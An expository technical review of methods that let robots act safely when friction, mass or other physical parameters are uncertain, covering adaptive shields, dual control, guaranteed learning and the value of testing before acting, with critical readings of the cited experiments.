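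### What the schedule achieved

In the main test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards and movable objects. Its mass, joint damping and actuator strength varied between environments. Han and Feng tested each controller in 64 new environments, with ten random seeds in each:

| Controller | Reward | Cost (limit 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with one set of physical values | 91.4 | 29.6 |
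| Trained with varied physics, no code | 83.2 | 35.9 |
| SPiDR, which adds a pessimistic cost bound during training | 43.4 | 11.2 |
| PEARL | 46.1 | 10.8 |
| Han and Feng's code without the risk schedule | 54.2 | 10.1 |
| Han and Feng's code with the risk schedule | 49.6 | 8.9 |

The code accounts for most of the reduction in cost. This fits another of Han and Feng's results. If two environments require different actions in the same state, and choosing the wrong one loses δ in reward, a policy without a code must lose at least δ/2 in one of the environments, however much data it trains on.

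The schedule had a smaller effect, lowering the cost from 10.1 to 8.9, with reported spreads of 1.5 and 0.9. It made the most difference early on. The cost stayed below the limit throughout with the schedule, but without it the cost began above the limit and fell as the encoder collected data. The risk level settled near 0.25 instead of zero because lowering it further barely changed the cost.

In a second test, an automated car had to smooth out stop-and-go traffic without getting too close to a collision. The cost limit was 20. The full method had a cost of 16.8, SPiDR had 18.5, and training with varied physics alone had 21.6. The full method also had a higher average reward than SPiDR, but both had spreads of 160 or more, so that comparison is less clear.

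Both "deployments" were in simulation. In some tests, the car's brakes had 20–50% of their default strength, below the 50–100% range used in training. The method's success in those tests is encouraging, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

### Checking a fitted model's errors

A code can also be part of a model that predicts the robot's motion. Kwon, Topcu and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Safety through Adaptive Shielding*, use a function encoder, which predicts the next state as

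x̂(t+1) = b₁g₁(x, u) + … + bₖgₖ(x, u).

Each g is a neural network trained in advance. During operation, the controller fits the coefficients b to recent transitions by least squares, which takes little computation. The policy receives b together with the state.

The coefficients are still a point estimate. The method represents uncertainty through conformal prediction, which uses the sizes of past prediction errors to bound the next one. In the standard version, a 95% bound based on 99 earlier errors is the 95th smallest of them. With fewer than 19 errors, this version gives no finite 95% bound.

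The shield first checks whether the current safety margin is large enough that no single action could use it up. If so, it passes the policy's action without further checks. Otherwise, it samples several actions from the policy, predicts the next state for each, and computes

score = predicted margin − 2LΓ,

where Γ is the conformal error bound and L is the most the margin can change per unit change in the features it depends on. The shield rejects actions that don't leave enough margin.

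Kwon, Topcu and colleagues prove a probabilistic safety guarantee for this design. Their constraint limits the long-run fraction of unsafe steps to a chosen δ, so it permits occasional violations. In simulated Safe-Gym tasks, including ones with hidden parameters outside the training range, they report that the design had significantly fewer violations than the baselines and needed little extra computation.

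An advantage of this approach over multiplied factors is that contradictory data increase the prediction errors and therefore the margin. But standard conformal prediction assumes that the order of the errors doesn't matter, which is rarely true for a moving robot. The adaptive version used here adjusts its bound over time, but it can respond to larger errors only after they occur. If the floor robot has braked only gently so far, its past errors will be small and its bound will be tight when it first needs to brake hard.

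The shield also predicts only one step ahead. If its margin is based on distance alone, it could let the floor robot keep going on a wet floor until the robot can no longer stop in time. Kwon, Topcu and colleagues add a training term that discourages actions with high long-term cost, and suggest predicting several steps ahead for complex tasks.

### Shielding with a cost budget

In *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) consider longer-term costs. Their policy adapts by reading a long history of its states, actions, rewards and costs, while its network weights stay fixed. The hidden context in their tests is the location of goals and obstacles or a target velocity, not friction or mass.

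An encoder turns the history and current state into one vector, with no distribution around it. Four critics each predict how much cost will follow an action, and the shield uses the highest prediction. It compares this with B, the part of the episode's cost budget that remains:

margin = B − highest predicted cost.

An action with a positive margin keeps its original weight. If the margin is negative, the shield multiplies the weight by e raised to the margin. For example, ignoring a rescaling of the costs, if B is 3 and two equally likely actions have predicted costs of 2 and 5, the second action's weight is multiplied by e⁻², or 0.14, and its probability falls from 50% to 12%. The deployed version also multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5 before the comparison, which makes the shield less strict than the formula suggests.

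The theorem limits how fast the margin can shrink. After one step, the best available margin is at least the chosen action's current margin minus the errors in the cost predictions and in the predicted change in the code. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues state that this doesn't certify safety over a whole run. Their bound for a whole episode adds up the errors from every step, so errors of only 0.1 per step would allow an excess cost of 7.5 over 75 steps.

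Across 100 test tasks in each of five simulated benchmarks, policies with the shield usually did better than the same type of policy without it. In a grid world with hidden obstacles, the shield raised the average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and lowered the cost from 1.66 to 0.87. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional runner, it reduced the cost by 81% but also reduced the return by 39%. The grid-world cost was 1.24 with one critic, 1.36 with two and 0.87 with four, so adding critics didn't steadily improve safety.

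The shield was not especially cautious when it had little history. Its cost started higher than the unshielded policy's in both the Point and Car navigation tasks, and became lower only in the third episode for Point and the second for Car. Each new episode starts with a full budget, and the shield doesn't reduce it when the history is short.

Long histories caused a different problem. The policies for Point and Car had trained with histories of 1,500 steps, or about 20 episodes. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues ran them for 100 episodes, always giving them only the latest 1,500 steps:

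| Task | Episode | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 20 | 0.64 | 1.7 |
| Point | 100 | 0.34 | 11.5 |
| Car | 20 | 0.91 | 1.4 |
| Car | 50 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Car | 100 | 0.05 | 2.3 |

The policies failed to maintain their performance even though the history never exceeded its training length. One possible reason is that after episode 20, the window no longer includes the early exploration that revealed the obstacles. A robot that successfully avoids obstacles produces little new evidence of where they are. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

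It is also unclear how badly the shield itself failed on Point. The main tests used budgets between 10 and 50 per episode. If the longer test did too, an average cost of 11.5 would often have been within budget, and the shield would rarely have needed to intervene. The budget can't explain why the robot also became much worse at reaching its goal.

### Variance and physical danger

Even if the encoder estimates a code's variance accurately, that variance may not indicate how dangerous the uncertainty is. The same is true of a named parameter such as μ. At 2 m/s, raising μ from 0.2 to 0.3 shortens the floor robot's stopping distance by 34 cm, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 shortens the distance by less than 4 cm. The same amount of uncertainty about μ therefore matters much more on a slippery floor.

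A learned code adds another difficulty because its scale is partly arbitrary. If one network multiplied the code by ten and the next divided it by ten, the robot would behave the same, but the code's variance would be a hundred times larger. The penalty for moving away from a standard bell curve limits this rescaling, but equal variances can still correspond to different risks.

Measurements by Kwon, Moeini and colleagues show that a smaller error in a code can come with a larger change in predicted cost. Their average error in predicting the next code was about 18 times smaller in the grid world than for HalfCheetah, but the resulting change in predicted cost was about eight times larger. These ratios are only a rough illustration, because the units differ between the tasks and the measurements are of prediction errors rather than posterior variances.

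A more direct method would draw several codes from the belief, predict the cost of the same action under each, and base the robot's caution on the worst predictions. The floor robot could then slow down because some codes represented a wet floor, even if the mean represented a dry one. None of the four newer methods here works this way. Han and Feng's L converts distance in the code into cost, but L is the same constant in every direction.

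## Can a robot plan for what it will learn while it moves?

Checking an action against several codes, or several values of μ, can make a robot slow down when it is unsure, but it doesn't make it find out whether slowing down was necessary. Most of the controllers described so far update their beliefs after each measurement, yet plan as if no more measurements were coming. In 1960, the Soviet control theorist Alexander Feldbaum developed a theory without this assumption, which he called dual control because every action both moves the system and affects what the controller will know about it.

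### Making the belief part of the state

Suppose the floor robot is driving along a corridor where people may step out, so it must be able to stop within half a metre. The floor is wet one day in ten. Without more evidence, the robot can drive no faster than 1.40 m/s. A short, hard tap on the brakes would show whether the floor is wet and take about half a second. Nine times out of ten, the robot could then drive at 2.80 m/s. This saves an average of 0.32 s for every remaining metre, so the tap saves time overall if the robot has more than about 1.6 m to go. Over ten metres, the average journey time, including the tap, falls from 7.1 to 4.4 s.

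A controller that holds its belief fixed while planning can't discover this. In its plans, the tap costs half a second and leaves the speed limit at 1.40 m/s. Dual control lets the belief change inside the plan. It uses dynamic programming, which works out the value V of each situation from the values of the situations that can follow it:

V(x, b) = max over u of E[ r(x, u) + V(x′, b′) ]

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) p(x′ | x, u, θ).

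Here r is the reward for one step, x′ is the next state, and b′ is the belief after the robot observes x′. The second line is Bayes' rule. The formula has no separate reward for learning, so a tap on the brakes is valuable only because b′ may allow a higher speed later.

In reinforcement learning, the same idea is called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. It combines the physical state and the belief into the state of an ordinary decision problem, in which the belief changes according to Bayes' rule.

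Planning is difficult because there are so many possible beliefs. Suppose the floor robot stores 100 distances, 100 speeds and five guesses for μ, with weights in steps of 10%. The weights can be distributed in 1,001 ways, so a table of values needs about ten million entries. If the brakes may also be worn, with five possible strengths, there are 25 combinations of friction and brake strength and 131 million ways to distribute the weights. The table then needs 1.3 trillion entries.

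Looking only a short way ahead reduces the computation but can hide the benefit of learning. In one second, the floor robot covers 1.40 m if it doesn't tap the brakes and an average of 1.33 m if it does. In two seconds, it covers 2.8 m without the tap and an average of 4.0 m with it. A controller with a one-second horizon would therefore never tap, however long the corridor.

### Tree search against certainty equivalence

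Slade, Culbertson and colleagues (2017) reported an early robotics test in *Simultaneous active parameter estimation and control using sampling-based Bayesian reinforcement learning*. They approximated the Bayes-adaptive problem with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of actions and outcomes and concentrates on those that have looked best so far. An extended Kalman filter represented the belief by a mean and a covariance, and the simulations included the filter's updates. They compared this method with a predictive controller that replanned at every step using the current best estimate.

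In the simpler of two simulated tasks, each controller had to push an object of unknown mass to a target and stop it there, despite random disturbances. The controllers did about equally well when the disturbances were small. With larger disturbances, the certainty-equivalent controller's reward fell rapidly as the initial uncertainty about the mass increased, while the tree search was mostly unaffected.

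That result depended on the reward. Tree search did much better when the penalty grew in proportion to the error, but slightly worse when it grew with its square. Slade and colleagues explain that small errors carry little penalty when squared, so a controller can do well without considering its uncertainty. This agrees with earlier results for linear-quadratic control, where certainty equivalence loses very little performance.

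The test doesn't show how much of the advantage came from learning. The tree search also accounted for the random disturbances, which the certainty-equivalent controller ignored, and this alone could have led to better plans. The advantage was smaller in the second task, pushing a box with five unknown parameters. Each decision there took 0.156 s on average, even with ten search iterations, but the controller had to act every 0.1 s.

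### When the slip is the evidence

The floor robot has a further problem, because the most informative event, wheel slip, is one it would normally avoid. If its designers forbid slipping, it may request only decelerations that the lowest μ in its belief set can supply. If the set starts at 0.2, the limit is 1.96 m/s². When the floor supplies that deceleration, the robot confirms only that μ is at least 0.2, which it already knew, so a strict ban on slipping prevents it from learning anything about grip.

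To learn more, the robot has to request a higher deceleration and risk a slip, but it can choose where to take that risk. From 1 m/s, it stops in about 0.25 m even on the worst floor, so brief, hard braking is harmless with a metre of clear corridor ahead. The same slip at 2.5 m/s in front of a wall could cause a serious collision.

The safety constraint should therefore cover the consequences of a slip, such as hitting the wall, not the slip itself. This works well for a wheeled robot moving in a straight line, but a legged robot on a staircase may have nowhere to slip safely.

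### Paying for information

A common shortcut is to add an information bonus to the task reward, to encourage exploration even when the controller's horizon is too short to include the benefit. The bonus often uses Fisher information, which measures how strongly a change in θ would change the probability of the data. For the floor robot, one measurement of deceleration with standard error σ gives (g/σ)² of information about μ if the wheels are sliding and none if they are not. If σ is 1 m/s², this information is about 96 for a measurement made during a slide, so an unbiased estimate of μ from that measurement alone has a standard deviation of at least 0.10.

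*Learning What Matters* uses such a bonus and adds up the information about different parameters. In this basic form, the bonus doesn't depend on what the robot already knows. The first and hundredth taps on the same floor each add 96 units, so a bonus large enough to justify the first tap would justify every later one. A bonus based on how much each tap reduces uncertainty would get smaller as the robot learned, but the designers would still have to decide how many seconds of delay a given reduction is worth.

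Slade and colleagues argue that a planner shouldn't need an explicit bonus for gathering information if its reward describes the task accurately, because it will gather whatever information the task requires. That seems right in principle, but it holds only if the planner looks far enough ahead.

*Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) replaces the weight with a budget for exploration. The planner generates pairs of policies, one that explores and a backup that continues the mission without exploring. It discards pairs that fail a safety check, then those whose predicted exploration cost exceeds the remaining budget. From the rest, it picks the exploratory policy that should reduce uncertainty most. If no pairs remain, the robot continues with the last policy it committed to. The safety check can cover every parameter value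 in the belief set or use random samples from it. The paper applies the first version to a quadcopter with unknown drag and the second to a racing car with unknown tyre grip.

Such a planner could allow the floor robot a tap at 1 m/s when the floor ahead is clear and reject one close to a wall. The budget limits how much the robot gives up to explore, but staying within it doesn't mean that what the robot learns will be worth the loss.

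### Requiring varied motion

Another approach is to require motion that is varied enough to identify every parameter. The standard condition is persistent excitation, which for models that are linear in the unknown parameters requires

∫ Φ(τ)ᵀΦ(τ) dτ ≥ cI over every interval from t to t + T.

The matrix Φ describes how strongly each parameter has affected the recent motion, I is the identity matrix, and T and c are positive constants. The inequality requires every interval of length T to provide at least c units of information about every combination of parameters. If the controller holds the earlier mass on a spring still, this condition is not met, because the data then contain no information about the damping.

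Because the condition applies to every interval, the robot can never stop exploring. The floor robot would have to brake hard every few seconds for as long as it operates, which makes sense if the floor may change but is wasteful if it can't. Finite excitation, a weaker condition, requires only that the measurements stored so far provide enough information about every combination of parameters. Both conditions apply to all parameters, whether or not they matter to the task.

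### Knowing the width before the reading

A third approach is to predict how much uncertainty will remain after a planned motion. Suppose the floor robot plans to brake so hard that its wheels will slide on any floor in its range, and its sensor error is at most 1 m/s². The robot can't predict the reading, but it knows the reading will narrow the range of μ to a width of at most 0.20, and it can use that fact in its plan before it brakes.

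Srinivasan, Panse and Chou (2026), in *Planning to Learn*, built a controller called A-SLS around this idea. It is an adaptive form of system-level synthesis, a method that plans a trajectory together with the feedback that will correct deviations from it. A-SLS assumes that θ is constant over the plan and that disturbances stay within known bounds.

Near a planned trajectory, the effect of θ on each step is roughly linear. After observing the next state, the robot can subtract the motion it can already account for. The remainder is a noisy measurement of θ, or of the parameter combinations that affect that step. The controller ignores combinations with very weak effects, because dividing by a tiny effect would greatly amplify the noise.

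With one parameter, let η be half the width of its range and m the largest possible measurement error. The controller moves its estimate a fraction K of the way towards the new measurement. The new half-width is then

(1 − K)η + Km.

The measured value doesn't appear in this formula, so the controller can compute the half-width for every future step while planning. If η is 0.3 and m is 0.1, the controller's rule gives a K of 0.9, and the half-width after one measurement is 0.12. Later measurements bring it closer to 0.1 but never below, because in the worst case every measurement errs in the same direction.

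The controller also adds the parameter estimate to the physical state, giving s = (x, θ̂). Its feedback can then respond to a change in the estimate as well as to an error in position. For a drone in an unknown wind, the plan already includes how much more to lean if the wind estimate rises. The reachable tube covers every possible outcome of this policy, and the controller tightens each constraint accordingly:

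g(z, v) + β ≤ 0.

Here z and v are the planned state and action, g is positive when the robot violates the constraint, and β is the most that the disturbances and the initial parameter error could increase g. A gust both pushes the drone and distorts its wind estimate, so treating these as independent errors would overestimate the danger. A-SLS models both as effects of the same gust, which gives a narrower tube.

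Informative motions lead to smaller values of β, so the planner already favours them somewhat. An optional cost term strengthens this effect by penalising trajectories that would give noisy measurements.

### What guaranteed learning can buy

Srinivasan and colleagues first simulated a car with two unknown parameters and compared A-SLS with a version that didn't adapt. In one model, the unknown forces acted through the same channels as the controls, so the controller could cancel them directly. The volume of A-SLS's position tube, averaged over the steps, was 18% of the non-adaptive version's. In the other model, the controller could not cancel the forces directly, and the figure was 53%.

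This difference matters for the floor robot. A drone that learns the wind's direction can lean into it, so the knowledge helps even in the worst wind, but knowing that a floor is wet doesn't help the robot stop any sooner. On a wet floor, tapping the brakes only adds half a second to a slow journey, so a planner that considered only the worst case would never do it. The tap is useful on the nine days in ten when the floor is dry, and a planner will choose to tap only if it takes those days into account.

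The comparison with a non-adaptive controller shows that adapting helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of predicting future learning. That effect may have been small on the cars. Averaged over the plan, the reported range of each parameter was only about 15% narrower than at the start, so much of the reduction in the tube probably came from feedback that used the new estimates. A better comparison is with two earlier controllers that adapt but plan with their current uncertainty. On a course with two obstacles, A-SLS had about a quarter of one controller's tube volume and 6% of the other's, but the three controllers also build their tubes differently.

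In a simulation of a quadcopter with three unknown wind parameters, adding the information cost reduced the average final distance to the goal from 0.034 to 0.012 m. With this cost, the quadcopter climbed before flying to its goal. Climbing made the measurements clearer, but the disturbances in this test were also weaker at higher altitudes, so better knowledge of the wind may explain only part of the improvement.

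On a simulated quadcopter moving in a vertical plane, A-SLS took a median of 5.5 ms to plan, compared with 188 and 887 ms for the two earlier controllers. Only A-SLS stayed within the 50 ms control step, partly because its solver is designed to run in parallel on a graphics card. All three reached the goal and followed their planned paths almost equally well, but A-SLS used less control effort. Its average tube volume was about the same as that of the 188 ms controller.

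The test was a weak one of control under uncertainty because the inverse mass was known to within 1% at the start. An ordinary controller using the best estimate might have done nearly as well, but Srinivasan and colleagues didn't include one. Small ranges also suit the method because it plans around the initial estimate and treats errors in the linear approximation as extra disturbances. Its bound on those errors has to cover the whole initial range of θ, even late in the plan, when the range should be narrower.

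The walking test had much more uncertainty. A simulated four-legged robot with 61 state variables had eight joints with unknown damping, each between −1.6 and 1.6. A-SLS kept the robot stable and clear of an obstacle in 38 of 40 runs, while the non-adaptive version kept it stable in 24. A gap that large would arise by chance well under 0.1% of the time. The simulator deliberately included errors beyond the assumed disturbance bounds, so the safety guarantee did not apply. The result is encouraging evidence that the controller is robust in practice, but it does not test the proof.

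Srinivasan and colleagues also flew a Crazyflie, a 35 g drone, 15 times. The unknown parameter was the acceleration produced by a given thrust command. The controller started with an estimate of 13.5 and a range of 11.5 to 15.5, while a separate measurement gave 12.26. Because the estimate was too high, the drone applied too little thrust and sank at first, then recovered as the estimate settled after about 0.55 s. It reached the goal in every run and stayed within its thrust limit. The guaranteed range shrank from 2 to about 1.1 on either side, much less than the estimate's error might suggest. The experiment did not compare the controller with any other, and hovering is a favourable case for learning because the thrust that keeps the drone in the air also reveals the parameter.

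### Updating the set only when it fits

A-SLS requires a firm bound on every disturbance, which random noise often lacks. A controller can use a posterior instead, but the region that contains θ with 95% probability moves as data arrive. Although the region usually shrinks, it may come to include values that it previously excluded. A plan that was safe for the old region may then be unsafe for the new one, so the controller is no longer guaranteed to always have a safe plan.

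*Safe Performance-aware Online Input Design* (Liu and Khosravi, 2026) solves this by updating the region only at selected times. It considers stable linear systems whose output is a weighted sum of recent inputs plus random noise. The weights are unknown, and the controller keeps a bell-curve posterior over them. The region is an ellipsoid around the posterior mean, and each new ellipsoid must lie inside the previous one.

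Suppose μ is the only unknown parameter and its current set is 0.30 to 0.70. New data give a posterior with a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The 95% interval is about 0.52 to 0.72, which extends beyond 0.70, so the controller keeps the old set. After more data, the mean is 0.60 and the standard deviation is 0.04, so the 95% interval is 0.52 to 0.68. This fits within the old set, so the controller adopts 0.50 to 0.70, the widest interval centred on 0.60 that the old set contains.

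The actual method requires a higher probability at each successive update. The allowed chances of error might be 2.5%, 1.25%, 0.625% and so on, which never add up to more than 5%. The probability that all the sets contain the true parameters is then at least 95%, however long the robot runs. This bound doesn't weaken each time the robot replans, unlike the one for the CVaR controller of Enwerem, Baras and Belta. It still depends on the prior and the noise model being correct.

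Liu and Khosravi choose inputs that minimize the tracking cost minus a weighted information bonus. The bonus adds up the information about all the parameters, and for this type of system the total is proportional to the squared size of the recent inputs. A constant input at full strength therefore gives the largest bonus. But if the output is a weighted sum of the last two inputs, a constant input reveals only the sum of the two weights.

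They acknowledge that the bonus may not vary the inputs enough, and propose adding a small random signal to every input and tightening the constraints to allow for it. They prove that the uncertainty about every weight then falls to zero in the long run, but this can be very slow. If the random signal is a tenth as large as the measurement noise and nothing else varies the input, reducing the standard error of each weight to 0.1 takes about 10,000 steps.

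All the tests were simulations. In a small problem with two unknown weights, a simplified version of the optimisation took 0.26 s on average instead of 26.64 s. In a larger problem, the set shrank noticeably only after there were more measurements than unknown weights, because each measurement gives information about only one combination of them. A controller that minimised the average tracking error learned faster than one that minimised the worst-case error. This fits the corridor example, where a robot that plans for the worst case has no reason to tap its brakes.

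### Learning only what the task needs

Liu and Khosravi point out that a model that is equally accurate everywhere can be inefficient or unnecessary when the robot has a specific task. If the floor robot also didn't know the mass of its load, a bonus for reducing total uncertainty could lead it to speed up and slow down repeatedly to estimate that mass. But when friction limits the braking, the stopping distance doesn't depend on the mass, so the robot would still have to drive at 1.40 m/s after learning it.

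The drawback of the random signal is that the controller eventually learns every weight, whether or not the task needs it. The main optimisation may be more selective. In the larger simulation, the controller first learned the weights on the most recent inputs, which usually affect the output most.

*Learning What Matters* found that the motion of 26 representative robots carried much more information about some of their physical parameters than about others. Often a few parameters accounted for most of the information. The paper's method selects the parameters that the data can identify and reduces the influence of the others on the bonus. In simulated and real navigation and manipulation tasks, selecting identifiable parameters improved performance by 35%, and reducing the influence of the others improved it by 22%.

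However, a parameter that is easy to identify may not matter to the task. If the floor robot has only braked gently, a rule that favours identifiable parameters could make the robot explore the mass instead of μ, although only μ determines whether it hits the wall.

*Active Noise Floor Estimation for Reliability-Optimal POMDPs* (2026) addresses a more useful question about uncertainty in a system's noise level. It takes a posterior or a set of plausible noise levels as given and examines whether narrowing it is worth the loss in task performance, instead of solving the full Bayes-adaptive problem. For the floor robot, the benefit of narrowing the uncertainty can be measured in time. Knowing μ saves an average of 3.2 s over ten metres of corridor, and knowing the mass saves nothing.

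## When should a robot test an object or surface before committing?

The floor robot can learn about friction from the braking it already does on its journey. Other tasks have a point of no return, such as when a robot lets go of a glass, puts its full weight on one leg or pulls hard on a stuck drawer. Before that point, the robot can sometimes stop and run a separate test. The test is worthwhile if the expected benefit of choosing a better action afterwards outweighs the drawbacks of testing.

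### The value of information

Suppose the floor robot can drive on at full speed, go slowly, or test the floor first. A crash has a penalty of 100, going slowly has a penalty of 3, and a test that is always right has a penalty of 1. If the floor is wet, driving on always ends in a crash. After a test, the robot drives on if the floor is dry and goes slowly if it is wet. When the chance of a wet floor is p, the average penalty is 100p for driving on, 3 for going slowly, and 1 + 3p for testing first.

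| Chance of a wet floor | Drive on | Go slowly | Test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 3% | 3 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 3 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 80 | 3 | 3.4 |

Testing is the best choice when p, the probability that the floor is wet, is between about 1% and 67%. Below that range, the floor is so likely to be dry that the risk doesn't justify a test. Above it, the robot will probably have to go slowly anyway.

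The value of information is how much the expected cost would fall if the robot could see the test result for free. When p is 10%, the best choice without a test has an expected cost of 3, and a free test lowers this to 0.3, so the information is worth 2.7. It is worth most, 2.9, when p is 3%, because driving on and going slowly then have the same expected cost. When p is 50%, the robot is most uncertain about the floor, but the information is worth only 1.5 because going slowly is clearly better than driving on and the test changes that decision only half the time.

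A test is useless if the robot would act the same way whatever the result. For the floor robot, this is true of braking gently and weighing its load.

Real tests are sometimes wrong. If the test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time on both wet and dry floors, testing first costs 2.5 when p is 10%, only slightly better than going slowly. The range of p in which testing is best shrinks to about 1.5% to 14%. Most of the extra cost comes from wet floors that the test reports as dry, because a false alarm only makes the robot go slowly unnecessarily.

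A more serious crash makes this imperfect test less attractive. If the penalty for a crash is 1,000 instead of 100, testing first carries a penalty of 11.5, and the robot should go slowly without testing. With a perfect test, the penalty would still be 1.3.

The test may also cause the accident it is supposed to prevent. If a hard tap on the brakes causes a crash on one in five wet floors, testing first has an expected loss of 3.2, even if the reading is always right. In that case, the robot should go slowly or find a safer place to test.

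### Pulling on doors and drawers

*Motion Belief Action* (MBA; Ghosh, 2026) applies this kind of calculation to household doors and drawers. For each one, MBA keeps a belief about the force needed to open it, the load it can hold when the robot leans on it, and whether something is blocking it. The robot can push the door or drawer lightly (a nudge), pull it open, lean on it (a brace) or decline to act. For a loose object that someone may have moved, it can also look again.

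Opening a part scores 1 and a failed pull scores −1. A brace scores 1 if it holds and −3 if it slips, and each nudge subtracts 0.1. If we ignore any later benefit from bracing, a pull is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 50%, and a brace is worthwhile if its chance of holding is above 75%.

MBA starts from the forces measured on similar parts nearby. In one set of three drawers, two had needed 9.9 and 8.8 N, so MBA estimated a median of about 9.8 N for the third, compared with 12.5 N for drawers in general. The force limit was 13.7 N. Nudging the drawer first was worth slightly less than pulling at once, so MBA pulled, and the drawer opened at 8.6 N.

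A nudge is more useful when the decision to pull is close. Suppose an unblocked drawer has a 60% chance of opening within the force limit and a 40% chance of moving under a nudge. Pulling at once scores 0.2 on average. In MBA's model, a drawer that moves under the nudge is certain to open, while one that stays still has only a one-in-three chance, so the robot doesn't pull it. Nudging first therefore scores 0.4 minus a penalty of 0.1 for the nudge, or 0.3. If the drawer's chance of opening were 80%, the robot would pull regardless of the nudge's result, so nudging would only lower the average score by 0.1.

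Ghosh also gives an upper limit on what any test can be worth for a decision to act or decline:

value ≤ (r₊ − r₋)(√(σ² + κ²) − κ)/2.

Here r₊ and r₋ are the scores for success and failure, and κ is the distance between the current chance of success and the chance at which acting becomes worthwhile. The standard deviation σ measures how far the test is likely to move the current chance of success. Computing this limit takes little computation, so a robot can use it to skip tests that can't be worth running.

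Parts that need more force to open also tend to hold more load (the correlation is about 0.4), so feeling the opening force gives some evidence about whether a brace will hold. But for a typical part, whose chance of holding differs from the threshold by 0.34, the formula limits the value of this evidence to about 0.07, which is less than the penalty for a nudge. Only 33 of the 121 test parts were close enough to the threshold for the limit to exceed this penalty, and the evidence was worth more than the penalty for only two parts.

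### What the nudge added

For the test on real furniture, Ghosh used recordings of a person, not a robot, opening doors and drawers in 17 locations with a force-sensing gripper, and worked out from them how each decision would have turned out. For each location, the force limit was the median opening force in the other locations, which fell between 11.9 and 14.0 N, and the nudge used half that limit. A nudge counted as moving the door or drawer if it had shifted 1 cm before the person's pull reached the nudge's force.

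| Method | Average score | Failed pulls and slipped braces |
|---|---|---|
| MBA | 0.304 | 7.4% |
| MBA, never nudging | 0.322 | 7.4% |
| MBA, always nudging | 0.065 | 28.9% |
| MBA, using only averages for each type of part | −0.075 | 25.6% |
| Earlier rule requiring a 90% chance of opening | 0.083 | 3.3% |

The measurements from similar parts improved the decisions substantially, but the nudge didn't. The difference between MBA and never nudging could easily be due to chance. However, across 420 combinations of force limits, loads and costs, never nudging was significantly better in 62 and significantly worse in none.

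One reason is that the planner treated the first movement under a nudge as proof that the part would open. A nudge detects the force at which a part starts to move, while a pull has to overcome the greatest resistance along the way. The starting force was typically 70% of that peak, and on 45% of the parts it was less than half. A drawer could therefore shift under a nudge and then jam.

This explains why always nudging did so badly. It scored 0.24 less than MBA with the recorded outcomes, but only 0.05 less when Ghosh replaced them with outcomes that matched the planner's model. Even then, MBA's selective nudging gained 0.007 over never nudging, which is too small to distinguish from zero. For most decisions, the evidence from similar parts was apparently already enough.

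The advantage over the earlier rule came from the choice of threshold. When Ghosh gave that rule the 50% threshold implied by the penalties, it scored 0.322, the same as never nudging. When the penalty for a failed pull was 9 instead of 1, neither MBA nor the earlier rule did better than leaving every part closed. According to the belief, 18 parts had at least a 90% chance of opening, but four failed to open when about one failure was expected.

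Ghosh also simulated MBA as a check on SmolVLA and Octo, two networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot motion. With a low force limit, MBA raised SmolVLA's average score from 0.101 to 0.165 and Octo's from 0.144 to 0.188, mostly by declining about half the pulls. But on drawers it lowered both scores from 0.234 to 0.170, because it declined more drawers that would have opened than drawers that would have failed.

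### When to look again

Looking is usually a safer test than touching, and MBA did better here. Acting on an object that is no longer there carries a penalty of 1, so the robot should look again whenever the probability that someone has moved the object is greater than the penalty for looking.

The chance that an object will stay where it is changes quickly after someone puts it down. In recordings from nine kitchens, people picked up about a quarter of objects within 30 seconds of putting them down. MBA therefore combines a high early chance of another pick-up with a slower rate for each object. Just after someone puts down a colander, MBA gives a 68% chance that it will still be there two minutes later. If the colander has already been still for a minute, the chance that it will stay for another two minutes is 93%. If the penalty for looking again is 0.1, the robot should look again in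 the first case but not in the second.

Ghosh measured how much worse these decisions were than decisions made with the object's location always known. The difference averaged 0.047 for MBA and 0.052 for the persistence filter, the best of three earlier methods. The improvement is small but statistically significant, and came from modelling the quick pick-ups.

### Simulating the action before carrying it out

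*Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* puts a test inside a safety filter. Its example is a simulated task in which one robot arm picks up a box and passes it to another. The filter doesn't know the box's mass or how well the grippers hold it. It works as follows:

1. It simulates the whole plan once, using a single estimate of mass and friction.
2. It finds the moments when the robot comes closest to dropping the box or overloading a motor.
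3. It simulates a single time step from each of those moments under many other values of mass and friction.
4. It gives each result a score from 0 (safe) to 1 (at the point of failure), and averages the scores using the probabilities in its belief.
5. It approves the plan if every average is below a set tolerance. Otherwise, the robot can carry out a safe probe and repeat the evaluation, or switch to a fallback policy.

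The experiment used a grid of 48 values for mass and 48 for friction. With a tolerance of 0.75, the filter rejected the original plan because of the load on the motors:

| Critical event | Score before the probe | Score after the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Box slipping | 0.733 | 0.319 |
| Motor overload | 0.781 | 0.367 |

However, the researchers did not run a probe, even in simulation. They replaced the belief by hand with one meant to represent the result of a successful probe. The new belief was much narrower, but it also assumed a lighter box (central mass 0.2 instead of 0.25) and more friction (central coefficient 0.8 instead of 0.5). The lower scores therefore reflect both knowing more about the box and having an easier box to lift.

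If the critical moment stays the same, a probe can't be expected to lower the score on average, because the score before the probe is the average of the possible scores after it, weighted by their probabilities. A fall from 0.781 to 0.367 could then have had a probability of at most about 35%, since no other result can score above 1. This limit is rough because the filter chose new critical moments for its second evaluation. But a robot that probes boxes will sometimes find one that is too heavy, a case the experiment didn't include.

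Averaging can also hide failures. A plan that scored 1 (a certain drop) on half of all possible boxes and 0.4 on the rest would average 0.7 and pass. A limit on the worst cases, such as CVaR, would reject it. The filter also assigns no penalty to probing, so it can't be used to decide whether probing is better than giving up on the plan.

### Choosing where to touch

When several tests are possible, a common approach is to choose the one expected to leave the least uncertainty. *BayesContact* (Kamireddypalli, Mattamala and colleagues, 2026) does this for a robot inserting a peg into a hole. The hidden quantity there is the hole's position and orientation, but the same method could also be used to choose tests for mass or friction.

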